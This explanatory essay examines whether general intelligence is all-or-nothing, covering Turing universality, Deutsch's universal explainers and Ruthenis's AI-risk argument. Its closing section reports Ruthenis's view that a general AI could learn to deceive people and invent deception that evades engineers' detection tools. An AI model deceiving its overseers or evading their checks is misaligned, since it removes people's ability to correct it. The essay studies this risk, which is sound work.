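# Is general intelligence all or nothing? The arguments from universality

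## What does universality mean for a computer?

General intelligence is the capacity of a person, animal or machine to handle a wide range of different and unfamiliar tasks, or to learn to handle them. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether it comes in degrees. On the binary view, a universality line separates generally intelligent systems from all others, and a system that crosses it gains new kinds of abilities. The physicist David Deutsch holds a version of this view about minds, and some writers on AI risk use a related argument to predict a sudden jump in what AI systems can do. On the graded view, animals, people and present AI systems all have some general intelligence, to differing degrees. A critic can also accept that the line exists but deny that crossing it would produce a jump.

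The binary view is modeled on the theory of computation, where there is a clear line between universal and non-universal computers. A computer is universal, or Turing-universal, if it can run any program that any computer can run, given enough time and memory. To make this definition exact, we have to define "computer", and the standard definition dates from 1936.

### Turing's machines

The British mathematician Alan Turing gave that answer in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936). The Entscheidungsproblem, or "decision problem", is the search for a mechanical test of whether a logical formula is provable. Turing started from a human clerk doing sums on squared paper. The clerk can distinguish a finite number of symbols, see a limited number of squares at once, and be in a finite number of relevant "states of mind". The symbols in view and the current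 state of mind together determine what the clerk does next. Turing replaced the paper with a tape one square high, and the clerk with a machine that has a finite number of internal states. At each step the machine reads one square. For every combination of state and symbol, a fixed table lists what the machine prints, whether it moves one square left or right or stays where it is, and which state it enters.

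A Turing machine can print 010101… forever using a table of two instructions. In state 1, it prints 0, moves right and enters state 2. In state 2, it prints 1, moves right and returns to state 1.

A machine like this does one job. Turing then showed that a single machine can do the job of every other if their tables are written as text. In his notation, state 1 becomes DA and state 2 becomes DAA, while a blank square is D, a 0 is DC and a 1 is DCC. The first line of the table above (in state 1, on a blank, print 0, move right, enter state 2) becomes DADDCRDAA. The universal machine starts with such a description on its tape and, to the right of it, keeps a running record of the described machine's tape and state. It then repeats a fixed cycle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* sets out in detail. It finds the state and symbol in the latest entry of the record,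 searches the description for the line that begins with the same pair, and copies out a new entry with the change that line prescribes. The cycle consists only of searching, comparing, copying and erasing strings of letters. De Mol (2025), in *Notes to Turing Machines*, traces the idea of a program as data, on which stored-program computers rest, to Turing's encoding of tables as text. An app on a phone has the same role as the description on Turing's tape.

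Universal machines have limits. Turing proved that no machine can examine the description of an arbitrary machine and determine whether that machine will go on printing digits for ever. If one could, an engineer could use it to build a second machine that goes through all descriptions in order, keeps those that pass the test, and copies the first digit of the first sequence, the second digit of the second, and so on. Eventually the second machine reaches its own description, which should pass, because the machine prints for ever. But it must then copy a digit that it has not yet worked out, so it stalls, and the test result is wrong. A machine is therefore universal if it can compute whatever any machine can compute, which does not include everything that can be defined.

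### The Church–Turing thesis

The Church–Turing thesis, named after Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church, is the claim that a Turing machine can carry out every "effective" method of computation. An effective method is a finite list of exact instructions that a person could carry out with pencil and paper in a finite number of steps, and that demands "no insight, intuition, or ingenuity", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*. Nobody can prove the thesis, because the everyday notion of computation has no exact definition.

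Logicians accept the Church-Turing thesis largely because very different definitions of computability turned out to pick out the same functions. Church's definition used repeated substitution in formulas and did not mention machines, yet Turing quickly showed that it picks out exactly the functions his machines compute. Later definitions, some based on registers and some on rules for rewriting strings, were also equivalent. The logician Kurt Gödel had found Church's proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory" and was convinced only when he saw Turing's analysis.

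The restriction to rote methods matters when the argument is applied to minds. The thesis covers the clerk's sums but leaves open whether the clerk's occasional flash of insight is also a computation.

### Why there are no degrees of universality

If U and V are both universal machines, U can run a description of V and so compute whatever V can. By the same reasoning, V can compute whatever U can. The two therefore compute exactly the same functions, and no machine can be "more universal" than either. They can still differ in speed and memory use. One step of V may take U thousands of steps and much more tape, so a universal machine can be too slow to be practical.

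The argument also makes it easier to prove that a new device is universal, because it is enough to show that the device can simulate one already on the list.

### A worked example: nested brackets

The simplest machine for checking whether the brackets in a text match is a finite automaton, which reads the text once from left to right and has no memory beyond a fixed number of states. If it has 100 states, at least two runs of between 0 and 100 opening brackets must leave it in the same state, because there are 101 possible runs. Suppose these runs have 40 and 73 brackets. Adding 40 closing brackets to each makes the first text correct and the second incorrect, but the automaton gives the same answer for both because it was in the same state when the closing brackets began. An automaton with more states can handle deeper nesting, but it still fails at some depth.

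The next step is to add a stack to the machine, a pile of symbols with no height limit that the machine can touch only at the top. The machine pushes every opening bracket onto the stack. At every closing bracket it pops the top symbol and checks that the two are of the same kind, and it accepts the text if the stack is empty at the end. It accepts ([]) because the square brackets match and then the round ones do. It rejects ([)] because it reaches a closing round bracket while a square one is on top. One stack can handle any depth of nesting and any number of kinds of bracket. According to course notes from the University of Illinois, a stack machine can model any recursive program that allocates no new memory as it runs and whose variables take values from a finite set.

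But a machine with only one stack has to pop everything above a symbol to reach it, losing those symbols in the process. For example, it cannot check whether the same word appears on both sides of a marker for words of any length, because the stack returns the first copy backwards.

A second stack solves this problem, because the machine can push onto one stack what it pops from the other. *Stack machines*, a set of University of Waterloo lecture notes, uses two stacks to simulate any Turing machine. One stack holds the part of the tape to the left of the reading head and the other holds the part to the right, each with the nearest symbol on top. The machine's internal state holds the symbol under the head. Suppose the tape reads a b c d e, with the head on c. The left stack has b on top of a, and the right stack has d on top of e. To replace c with x and move left, the machine pushes x onto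 the right stack and pops b from the left one. The head is now on b, and the tape reads a b x d e. If the head moves past the used part of the tape, the machine finds the marker at the bottom of a stack and supplies a blank.

With two stacks, the machine is universal, meaning it can compute every computable function. Adding more stacks doesn't let it compute anything new, because a Turing machine can store any number of stacks side by side on its tape and update them one at a time. Deutsch calls a change like the one from one stack to two a "jump to universality".

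### Grades below the line

Computers that fall short of universality differ widely in power. MacCormick (2018), in *Context free languages and push down automata*, places finite automata and Turing machines at two extremes, with one-stack machines among those in between. A machine that can look down into its stack without popping recognises more languages than an ordinary stack machine, and so does a Turing machine confined to the stretch of tape that its input occupies.

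The primitive recursive functions are much higher up. A program can compute them using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before the loop starts. They include addition, powers, the test for prime numbers and almost every function that people use in practice, and the programs for them always finish. A language limited to such loops is still not universal, because it can't compute the Ackermann function, a computable function from the 1920s that grows faster than any primitive recursive function. The class has infinitely many levels, since each extra depth of loop nesting lets programs compute more functions. Allowing one open-ended loop, of the form "repeat until such-and-such happens", makes the language universal.

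So computing has a sharp line between universal and non-universal machines, and many levels of power below it. Anyone who argues from computers to minds has to account for both. Even if full generality has a definite boundary, the systems below it could still differ from one another, and some could come close to it for practical purposes.

### How little it takes

A universal system can also be surprisingly simple. One example is Rule 110, a cellular automaton made of a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1 and all update together at every tick according to their neighbours. *Complexity Analysis in Cyclic Tag System Emulated by Rule 110* (2013) gives the rule as an eight-entry table. A cell is 1 at the next tick if it or its right-hand neighbour is 1 now, unless the cell and both its neighbours are all 1. A single 1 on a row of 0s grows leftwards into 11, 111, 1101 and then 11111.

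Matthew Cook proved that this rule is universal. *A Computation in a Cellular Automaton Collider Rule 110* (2016) places his result at the end of a series of ever simpler universal automata that began with John von Neumann's, whose cells each had 29 possible states. Cook's proof uses the shortcut described above. *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (2009) shows each stage of translating a Turing machine into Rule 110, the last intermediate stage being a cyclic tag system.

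That system consists of a string of digits and a list of words that the machine cycles through. At each step it deletes the first digit of the string, and if that digit was a 1, it adds the current word to the end. In the example from *Computability and Tiling Problems* (2023), the words are 101, 110 and 10, and the string starts as 11. It becomes 1101, then 101110, then 0111010. Rule 110 simulates this system using groups of small patterns that travel along the row and collide. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) reports that the simulation slows the computation by no more than a polynomial factor, provided the row starts in a suitable pattern.

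A computer with only one kind of instruction can also be universal, if it has unlimited memory. In one well-known design, the instruction subtracts the number in one memory cell from the number in another, then jumps to a stated place in the program if the result is zero or less. To add two numbers, the machine subtracts the first from a cell containing zero, which gives its negative, and then subtracts that negative from the second.

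These systems show that a computer can be universal without being clever. A row of cells under Rule 110 does nothing of interest until someone codes a program into its starting pattern, and any cleverness in what it then does comes from that program.

### Finite memory

Turing's definition puts no limit on tape or time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that without these idealisations, a function might count as uncomputable merely because someone ran short of paper. It adds that some computable functions may need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could provide. Lecture notes from St. Francis Xavier University therefore describe the Turing machine as more powerful than any real-world computer.

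Strictly speaking, a physical computer is a large finite automaton, so the bracket argument applies to it. A memory of n bits has 2ⁿ possible states. With two kinds of bracket, there are 2ᵈ different runs of d opening brackets. Each run needs its own sequence of closing brackets, so each must leave the computer in a different state. If d is greater than n, the computer has too few states. A computer with 8 gigabytes of memory and no other storage has about 69 billion bits, so it must fail on some texts with brackets nested more than about 69 billion deep.

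People still reasonably call such a computer universal, because its limit comes from its supply of memory and its design would work unchanged with any amount of added storage. The 100-state automaton is limited by its design, which includes no instructions for using a longer tape. But this sharp distinction is between idealised machines. Which problems a real machine can solve still depends on how much memory and time it has, and both come in degrees.

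### Computing, learning and explaining anything

In arguments about minds, "universal" can refer to three different abilities. A computer that is universal in Turing's sense can compute anything computable. A universal learner could learn any computable regularity, given enough data, time and memory. A universal explainer, in Deutsch's term, could create and understand any explanation that anyone could understand.

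The proofs in this section are only about computation. An office computer that runs only a payroll program is universal in Turing's sense, apart from its limited memory, yet it neither learns nor explains. If programs for universal learning or universal explanation exist, that computer could run them given enough time and storage, but being able to run them does not mean it has them. A program might also learn without explaining, for example by finding the pattern of the tides in old harbour records and forecasting them well without any account of the moon's pull.

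## What is Deutsch's case that a mind either is a universal explainer or is not?

The idea that one all-purpose ability sets people apart is older than computers. In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), René Descartes called reason a universal instrument that serves in every kind of situation. In Part V he imagined machines that looked and behaved like people. He thought they might do some things better than we do, but that each action would need its own arrangement of parts, and no machine could hold enough arrangements to cope with everything life brings. He thought animals lacked reason too.

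Deutsch keeps the contrast between one general instrument and many special ones, but he thinks a machine could have the general one. In his view, it is a program that human brains already run, and a computer could run it too if anyone knew how to write it. He made the case in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). A reviewer in *Physics Today* took the book's theme to be the universality of the kind of reason that seeks explanations, and its unlimited power to solve problems.

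### Explanations and their reach

For Deutsch, an explanation is a claim about what exists and how it behaves that accounts for what we observe. Kagach's *The Beginning of Infinity Handbook*, which reprints long passages of the book, includes Deutsch's example of a conjuring trick. Someone who has often seen the trick can correctly predict that the person sawn in half will walk back on stage unharmed, but being right doesn't help them understand how the conjurer does it.

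A good explanation is also hard to vary, because every detail in it helps account for what it explains. The ancient Greeks explained winter by the grief of Demeter, goddess of agriculture, whose daughter Persephone had to return to the underworld once a year. If they had learned that the southern hemisphere has its summer during their winter, they could have added that Demeter drives the warmth south when she is sad. With a few other changes, the story would fit seasons that came once a week. The modern explanation, that the Earth's axis is tilted, implies that the two hemispheres must have opposite seasons, and nobody can change that consequence while keeping the rest of the explanation.

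Some explanations solve problems their authors never had in mind. Deutsch calls this their "reach", and he holds that an explanation's content determines how far it reaches. Einstein's theory of gravity applies on Mars as well as on Earth because it is a theory about all matter, whereas even an excellent map of the Earth contains no information about the surface of Mars. At the end of chapter 5, Deutsch adds that people also have infinite reach in their ability to understand explanations, and that this ability is one case of a wider phenomenon he calls universality.

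### From tally marks to digits

Deutsch devotes chapter 6 to the "jump to universality", in which a gradually improving system undergoes "a sudden large increase in functionality" and becomes universal in some domain. His fullest example is the writing of numbers.

The oldest method is the tally, with one mark for each thing counted. It can record any whole number, but it makes arithmetic slow. A herdsman who has forty marks for forty goats and sells twenty must strike out twenty marks one by one. To check whether two large tallies are equal, he has to pair off their marks. Grouping the marks helps, because people can take in a group at a glance. The Romans went further and gave groups their own symbols, from I for one up to M for a thousand. To double 70, written LXX, a clerk puts two copies together to get LLXXXX, then exchanges the two Ls for a C to get CXXXX, or CXL for short.

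That saves a lot of work until the numbers far exceed the largest symbol. A million takes a thousand Ms, and someone has to count them to tell it apart from a million and one thousand. With a new symbol for a million, the same problem would arise at a billion. However many symbols the Romans added, there would always be a highest one, and writing numbers far above it would again mean tallying.

The Hindu-Arabic numerals removed the difficulty with ten symbols and one rule, that the value of a digit depends on its position. The 2 in 204 means two hundred, and the 0 keeps it in the hundreds place. To add 478 and 256, a child adds 8 and 6, writes 4 and carries 1, adds 7, 5 and the carried 1, writes 3 and carries 1, then adds 4, 2 and the carried 1 and writes 7, which gives 734. The child needs to know only the sums of single digits and how to carry, and the same procedure works for numbers with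 three million digits.

The example also shows that a system is universal only relative to a domain. Tally marks were already universal for recording whole numbers, and numerals with place value were also universal for doing arithmetic without tallying. Kagach describes this as a hierarchy of universalities.

People can come very close to such a jump without making it, as Archimedes did. He devised a system for huge numbers and used it to calculate how many grains of sand would fill the celestial sphere. The system's largest number has more than 800 million digits in our notation. He had extended the system twice by the same method and could have kept extending it forever, but he stopped at a highest number. Deutsch suggests that the Greeks may have had no concept of an abstract number, so a numeral had to refer to a collection of things, even if they were imaginary.

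### Letters, looms and genes

Writing followed a similar course. Early scribes had a picture for each word and could add a word only by inventing a picture and teaching it to everyone else. Some then began to spell words by sound, as if an English scribe wrote "treason" with a tree and a sun. This rule covered words that had no picture, but it failed for new words of one syllable. An alphabet covers every possible word of a language, including those no one has coined yet, because people build all their words out of a few dozen sounds. The scribes wanted to keep inventories and tax records, not to cover every possible word, and they found a rule easier to add than another picture.

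Before a jump to universality, people make a special object for each task, and afterwards they adapt one universal object to all of them. A printer with movable type, for example, rearranges the same letters for each page. In 1801 Joseph Marie Jacquard built a loom that could weave any pattern punched into a set of cards. Charles Babbage designed a steam-powered computer, the Analytical Engine, that could have done any calculation programmed into it, but it was never built. Deutsch dates the jump in the computer industry to about 1970, when several companies produced microprocessors, which are universal computers on a single chip. Since then, washing machine manufacturers have been able to buy a general computer and program it to run their machines. The same chip could do astrophysics calculations if it had enough memory and a suitable screen and keyboard.

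Deutsch also applies the idea to the genetic code, which took shape among very simple forms of life, first in RNA and then in DNA. Organisms have since used it to build bodies far beyond anything in the environment where it began. This case is less complete than the others, because Deutsch can name the regularity that gives the alphabet its reach, but nobody has yet identified the one behind the genetic code.

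### Why the system has to be digital

Numerals, alphabets, computers and the genetic code all use a limited set of distinct symbols. Deutsch thinks this is necessary for universality, and explains why with another example about goats, in which a herdsman measures his flock by length. As each goat leaves the pen, he reels out string equal to its length, and in the evening he reels in the same length as each goat returns. If all the string is back in when the last goat returns, the flock is complete.

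Each measurement is slightly wrong, and the errors add up. If each goat is a metre long and each measurement is off by up to a centimetre, the total could be off by the length of one goat after a hundred animals. The herdsman could measure each goat several times and take the middle value, but he compares lengths by the same imperfect means, so some error remains at every step. He can't find the error by looking at the string, because any length might be the right one.

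A short or crooked tally mark is still one mark, and whoever copies the tally replaces it with a clean one. Similarly, a computer circuit with two permitted voltages returns a drifting voltage to the nearer of the two. Small errors therefore do not accumulate, and a calculation can run for as many steps as it needs. An analogue computer, which works with continuous quantities as the string does, becomes inaccurate after a limited number of steps. Deutsch therefore says that no universal analogue computer can exist, and that without error correction the growth of knowledge would also have a limit. Kagach counts the brain as digital because at any moment a neuron either fires or doesn't.

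### The argument in steps

Deutsch's argument about minds draws on several of his works. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. A universal computer can emulate any physical object as closely as we like, given enough time and memory.
2. A brain is a physical object, so a computer could do whatever a brain does. A brain is also itself a universal computer.
3. Anything that creates explanations does so by conjecture and criticism.
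4. The only other limits on a mind are speed and memory, and technology can extend both.
5. Therefore no being can understand anything that people could not also understand.

The claim about emulation goes back to *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (Deutsch, 1985), which turned the Church–Turing thesis into a principle of physics. The thesis is about what a clerk can work out by rote. Deutsch's principle says that "a universal model computing machine operating by finite means" can perfectly simulate "every finitely realizable physical system", which means anything on which someone could experiment. The simulation is perfect if some program makes the computer's outputs follow the same probabilities as the object's, so that nobody could tell the two apart by preparing inputs and measuring outputs. A machine operates by finite means if it works in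 steps, each step moves and depends on only a finite part of it, and someone can write down its rule in full.

In this strict form, the principle is false of Turing's machine in classical physics. A swinging pendulum has a continuum of possible positions, but a Turing machine has only as many possible finite inputs as there are whole numbers, which is a smaller infinity. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer and showed that quantum theory is compatible with the principle. The only functions of whole numbers his machine can compute are those a Turing machine can compute too. In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, Deutsch states the principle more loosely, as the claim that a general-purpose computer can emulate physical objects "in arbitrarily fine detail". He also rejects the suggestion that the brain owes its special abilities to quantum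 computation, and on that view an ordinary computer would be enough to reproduce them.

The 1985 paper presents the principle as an empirical claim, like the conservation of energy. No single experiment could refute it, since nobody can test infinitely many programs to show that none of them simulates a given object. But if a theory that contradicted it survived every serious test, physicists would have to give the principle up. Logic does not guarantee the principle. According to Deutsch, we can do even mental arithmetic only because the laws of physics happen to permit objects that add and multiply. He later made a stronger claim in a 2012 essay, quoted in the discussion thread *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, where he writes that the universality of computation was a guess until he proved it in the 1980s. The proof assumes quantum theory, so the principle is only as secure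 as the physics behind it.

### Brains as universal computers

If the principle is true, a computer could in theory emulate a brain down to its neurons. The philosopher John Searle has objected that people always compare the brain to the most complex machine of their day, first clockwork, then steam engines, then telephone exchanges, and that the computer is just the latest metaphor. Deutsch replies, in a passage from *The Beginning of Infinity* included in Eliason's extracts, that a computer can simulate other objects and a steam engine cannot. In his view, we should therefore expect a computer to be able to do what neurons do because of known physics, not because of a metaphor.

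He makes a similar reply to Ada Lovelace, who worked with Babbage on the Analytical Engine. Lovelace understood that it could run any calculation but denied that it could originate anything. Deutsch thinks she missed the universality of physical law. Her brain obeyed the same laws as everything else, so the Engine could have simulated it, though very slowly and with an enormous number of punched cards.

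The reverse claim, that a brain can run any program a computer can, matters more for the conclusion. On his interview podcast, in the episode *David Deutsch*, Patel asked why AIs would be no more fundamentally intelligent than humans. Deutsch first answered that brains are "Turing-complete" (Turing-universal), so their only hardware limits are speed and memory. The claim is easy to believe because anyone with paper and patience can, like Turing's clerk, follow the table of a universal machine.

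Deutsch argues that if some thought or feeling needs special hardware, people who lack that hardware could add it. Suppose one part of the brain produces love, and someone is born without that part. It affects the rest of the brain only through electrical signals and chemicals, so an artificial device that worked out which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust could replace it. The person could then feel love. If some alien had a brain region for a kind of insight that humans lack, people could add that to themselves in the same way.

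### Conjecture and criticism

Universal hardware is not enough to make a universal explainer, as the office computer with its payroll program shows. Deutsch also needs a claim about the program that people run, which he takes from the philosopher Karl Popper. Popper held that people arrive at theories by guessing, not by deriving them from observation, and then look for errors in their guesses, by experiment where they can and by argument where they cannot. Deutsch's evidence is that many explanations concern things nobody had experienced. No one had seen a nuclear explosion before 1945, but physicists accurately predicted the first one, which they could not have done by assuming that the future would be like the past.

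In his 2019 essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch finds the same process in the learning of simple skills. A child watches an adult cut a groove in a piece of wood and gather dry kindling to put in it. To copy this successfully, the child must guess what each action is for, because it will never see exactly the same movements with the same piece of wood again. Most first guesses are wrong, so the child also needs a way to correct them. Deutsch thinks early people used their creativity almost entirely for this sort of copying. Bayesian updating, the rule for revising probabilities as evidence comes in, would not be enough for the child, because it only shifts confidence among existing guesses and can't produce a new one.

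If all explanations are created this way, aliens and artificial minds must create theirs as people do. They may be faster or start with different ideas, but they have no other method that would lead them to explanations people can't understand.

### What could still be beyond us?

Deutsch accepts that the remaining differences, speed and memory, matter in practice, since no human could finish some problems within the age of the universe. But people have been adding to their memory since they invented writing, and he quotes Einstein's remark, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." If engineers build a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use that computer, or build the same technology into themselves.

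Chapter 3 deals with the opposite view, which Deutsch takes from the astronomer Martin Rees. Rees thinks that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if the limit is one of speed or memory, computers can remove it. If people would still be unable to understand something however much computing power they had, then he thinks Rees is claiming that part of the world has no explanation. A realm that only superhumans can understand would play the same part as the gods in the story of Persephone, since we could put anything into it and no observation would count against us.

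This reply rests on a more general claim in the same chapter. Deutsch argues that every physical change is either forbidden by the laws of nature or achievable by people with the right knowledge. His reason is that if some change stayed out of reach whatever anyone knew, that would be a regularity in nature that needed an explanation, and the explanation would be a law forbidding the change.

### Why there are no partial explainers

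So far the argument is about what could be above people. It leaves open whether a lesser mind could explain some things and not others. On the binary view none could, and Deutsch has several reasons for thinking so.

One of Deutsch's arguments is based on a pattern he describes in chapter 6. Systems that became universal did so through a small change in their rules, after a long period in which their makers had only extended them item by item. He expects artificial intelligence to arrive in the same way, from a much less powerful starting point.

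Another argument concerns what creativity is. Any chess position has a finite tree of possible continuations, and engineers have improved chess programs since the 1940s by confining their search more tightly to the branches that are likely to win. A human player may instead lose interest in winning and play for a beautiful position, or invent a new game. Deutsch thinks a search for understanding has to be open in this way, because its aims are themselves ideas that may turn out to be mistaken. If a designer settles in advance which ideas a program can never consider, the program is not looking for explanations at all. On this reasoning, a chess program is not even a weak explainer, and making it better at chess does not make it one. He told Patel that the same holds for a cat that works out how to open a door, which he attributes to a sophisticated inherited program.

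Deutsch also separates thinking from imitating it, and agrees that imitation can come in degrees. The 1960s chatbot ELIZA answered people using templates. Its successors might fool people for longer and longer, but he denies that this would bring them closer to thinking. He judges them by where the knowledge in their answers came from. A good joke is evidence that a program thinks only if the program, rather than its programmer, created the joke. The words may be identical either way, so a judge needs an explanation of how the program works.

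Deutsch does not claim to have proved that there is nothing in between. In chapter 7 he guesses that every AI, by which he means a machine that really thinks, would be a general-purpose explainer and therefore a person. He concedes that there could be other levels of universality between such a machine and a full universal explainer, just as numerals had more than one level, and that consciousness and similar attributes might each have a level of their own. But he tentatively assumes that a system could not have one of these attributes without the others, because in humans they all seem to have arrived together, in one jump, and because he knows of no plausible argument that they belong to different levels or can exist separately.

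### What follows for artificial minds

Deutsch uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean a program with the same general ability as a person. He concludes that engineers will not create one by adding abilities one at a time to existing programs, just as scribes would not have arrived at an alphabet by drawing more pictures. According to *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's summary of a talk he gave in Cambridge, progress in AI is not progress in AGI, and an AI, considered as a program, is the opposite of an AGI. In 2012 he wrote that sixty years of work on AGI had produced no progress at all.

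Deutsch also does not think that engineers can train a program towards AGI by setting it a target and rewarding success. A tester can check an ordinary program's outputs against its specification, but a mind that chooses its own aims has no specification. He adds that nobody could prove from such a mind's initial state which thoughts it will never have, without running it. This resembles Turing's proof that no general method can predict whether a machine will print for ever.

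Deutsch thinks an AGI would also be a person, because he defines people by their ability to create explanations, whatever they are made of. In the Oxford Martin School version of his essay, he says that depriving a running AGI of its computer would be murder, or at least false imprisonment, and that programming it while it ran would be education. If someone copied it a billion times, society would have to decide whether all the copies could vote. AGIs could be dangerous, but in the way that humans are, and he thinks an open society should give them full rights and bring them up as members.

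Deutsch argues that all universal computers have the same range, so human brains can think anything an AGI can, once technology has made up the difference in speed and memory. On this view, the fear that AGIs will one day be as far above us as we are above ants fails for the same reasons as Rees's comparison with chimpanzees. The argument is about which thoughts are possible, so individuals can still differ greatly in what they produce. Deutsch allows that one exceptionally creative person can be thousands of times as productive as most others. Apart from brain damage, he attributes such differences to what people have learned and what they want.

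Deutsch draws his most specific inference from genetics. Humans can create explanations and, he holds, apes cannot. Whatever makes the difference must be in our genes, and human DNA differs from chimpanzee DNA in relatively few places. The information needed to turn an ape's mind into a universal explainer must therefore fit into those differences, along with the instructions for everything else that distinguishes the two species. He also guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone could make the necessary changes to its neurons, which would make the difference one of software.

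Deutsch concludes that the answer "cannot be all that difficult", and that a single idea may be all that programmers lack to build AGI. But it would have to be one of the best ideas anyone has ever had. He expects it to come from philosophy, through a better understanding of how people make conjectures, before anyone can program it. He can therefore think the missing piece is small and still say, as he did in Cambridge, that there was no sign of AGI being imminent.

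## Why do some writers on AI risk think general intelligence is binary?

Some people who worry about AI also think that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, but they draw a much darker conclusion than Deutsch does. Thane Ruthenis made their argument most fully in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims people intend. Ruthenis thinks we will get only one attempt at it, because AI systems will become far more capable once they are generally intelligent, and the safety methods that worked until then will fail.

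He traces this pessimism to a single belief, that a system either is an AGI or isn't, "with nothing in-between". In his view, any AGI can do kinds of things that no lesser system can, and it works differently inside. He admits that it may seem odd to expect one principle behind all general intelligence, since human thinking is complicated, messy and poorly understood.

### Two analogies from mathematics

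One of Ruthenis's arguments is that an important capability can be all or nothing, as in computing, where a system either is Turing-complete (Turing-universal) or isn't.

His other analogy is probability theory, which he regards as the one correct way to reason from limited information. He refers to a textbook by the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who derived the rules of probability from a few requirements. For example, a reasoner must express how plausible something is as a number, and if there are two ways to work out an answer, both must give the same number. Apart from the choice of scale, these requirements leave only the familiar rules:

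- P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)
- P(A) + P(not A) = 1

By the first rule, the chance that the top two cards in a shuffled pack are both aces is 4/52 × 3/51, or 1 in 221. People who break the rules can end up accepting bets that are certain to lose them money. Suppose someone is 60% sure that it will rain tomorrow and also 60% sure that it won't. They should be willing to pay 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and 60p for another that pays £1 if it stays dry. They would spend £1.20 and get back £1 whatever the weather. Ruthenis concludes that reality can force everyone who reasons correctly to use the same form of reasoning.

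He adds that both are low bars, because it takes very little to make a system universal and the axioms of probability are simple.

For Ruthenis's argument to work, general intelligence must be both all or nothing and the same in every system that has it, but each of his analogies has only one of these properties. Universality is all or nothing, but universal systems can work in very different ways, as Turing's machine and Rule 110 do. Probability theory has one correct form, but people can follow it more or less closely, and most of us follow it rather badly. Ruthenis offers the analogies only to show that such things are possible, so he still has to show that general intelligence has both properties.

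### Modelling anything

Ruthenis's main argument starts from the claim that people can model any mathematical object. We do this by grouping parts into wholes, so that we have less to keep in mind. A long series of chess moves becomes a strategy, a mass of traders becomes a market, and a string of words becomes a scene in a story. The wholes follow different rules from their parts. A novelist can learn almost nothing about plot from grammar, and a ball doesn't behave like the particles it is made of, yet people learn to think at each of these levels.

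He reasons that if mathematics can describe everything in the world, then people can understand anything in it. Some systems may be too complicated to hold in the head, but pen and paper help with those, and he considers this limit only quantitative.

When a commenter under the post asked what he would expect to see if he were wrong, he said that animals' minds would differ more from one another and that we would often be unable to understand them. We might watch octopuses perform a series of actions that plainly benefited them without being able to work out why. There would also be natural processes that nobody could begin to model. He thinks we have found nothing like this. This is weak evidence, though, because people might not recognise such a process. They could easily mistake it for random noise or for a problem that science will solve one day.

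He also claims that any capable agent needs this ability. An agent is part of the world it acts in, so the world is always too big for its mind to hold, and it has to rely on summaries. The world has patterns that can be summarised briefly, but the agent can't know in advance what they will look like. The patterns of chemistry, for example, are nothing like those of geopolitics. Ruthenis concludes that an agent must be able to model anything, just as it must follow the rules of probability.

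That conclusion is too strong. A rat is also much smaller than its world, yet it gets by without chemistry or geopolitics because it only has to cope with the places where rats live. The argument works better for an agent that might have to cope with any environment, but saying that such an agent needs a fully general ability is close to repeating the definition.

### A planner that can use any model

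There is an obvious objection to the analogy with computers. Engineers have been building universal computers for decades, and the machines did not become intelligent as a result. When a commenter pressed him on this, Ruthenis replied that general intelligence is not the same thing as Turing-completeness. He now said that a system needs two things to be universally capable:

1. a way of constructing any mathematical object, so that it can describe any new environment, which is where Turing-completeness comes in
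2. an algorithm that can take any object constructed in this way and use it to make plans

He reserves the term "general intelligence" for the planning algorithm, because a model of the environment isn't enough. A system that has just built an accurate model of an unfamiliar environment won't know what to do there if it formed all its habits of action elsewhere. It could learn by trial and error, but that takes practice. A general planner could work out what to do from the model alone.

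Ruthenis asks you to imagine that you have completely forgotten noughts and crosses. Someone tells you the rules and gives you an hour to think before you play against a machine that moves at random. Ruthenis expects you to win easily without practice. You might play some games in your head, but he doesn't think you would begin with random moves even there. You would see from the rules that the centre is a good square to take, because it lies on four of the eight possible winning lines, while a corner lies on three and the middle of a side on only two.

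He contrasts this with an animal that eats some of a new fruit and learns from the taste whether the fruit is good. The animal therefore learns what the fruit is and what to do about it at the same moment, whereas a person can form a concept first and find a use for it later.

The example accurately describes something people do, but doing it may not require a universal planner. Cognitive scientists have explained much of how people approach unfamiliar games by modeling them as planners who consider only a few possible continuations, never look far ahead, and judge moves by simple goals. A planner like that could handle many new games and still fail at other kinds of problem.

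Ruthenis says that the planning algorithm is all or nothing because it needs Turing-completeness to work, and Turing-completeness is all or nothing. But needing Turing-completeness doesn't by itself make the algorithm all or nothing. You either have a driving licence or you don't, and you need one to drive legally, but licensed drivers vary a great deal in skill. His definition does create a sharp line, because it requires a planner to be able to use "any" possible model. But he has not shown that a planner able to use nearly all of them would be much worse in practice. His critic also pointed out that researchers had already combined universal modelling with planning, as in a theoretical design called AIXI, without a great leap in results. Ruthenis answered that the algorithm only becomes useful once a system already has a rich model of the world and many rules of thumb to work with. He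 thinks programmers would have found it last century if it were useful in simple programs.

### Why he thinks a safe specialist is impossible

Ruthenis also thinks general intelligence is inseparable from pursuing goals. A general planner doesn't need a fixed goal and can accept any goal it is given, but it can't take a step without one. He compares a step with no goal to sending a computer an empty query.

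This rules out building an AI that is brilliant at mathematics or engineering but harmless at everything else, a plan many people find attractive. The objects in one field of mathematics behave quite differently from those in another, so a system that could invent a new field would have to cope with abstractions no one had given it. Ruthenis thinks the same ability would let it work out how to deceive people, and that a system without it would be safe but not much use. He says the same of AI assistants that might help solve the alignment problem.

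Ruthenis expects safeguards to fail for a similar reason. Suppose engineers find the parts of a system that it uses for deception and remove them. That might be enough for a system with a fixed set of skills, but a generally intelligent system could develop a new way to deceive that the engineers' tools would not detect. He allows for a delay between a system gaining general intelligence and anyone being able to see it, but he thinks we would probably miss our chance to use that delay.

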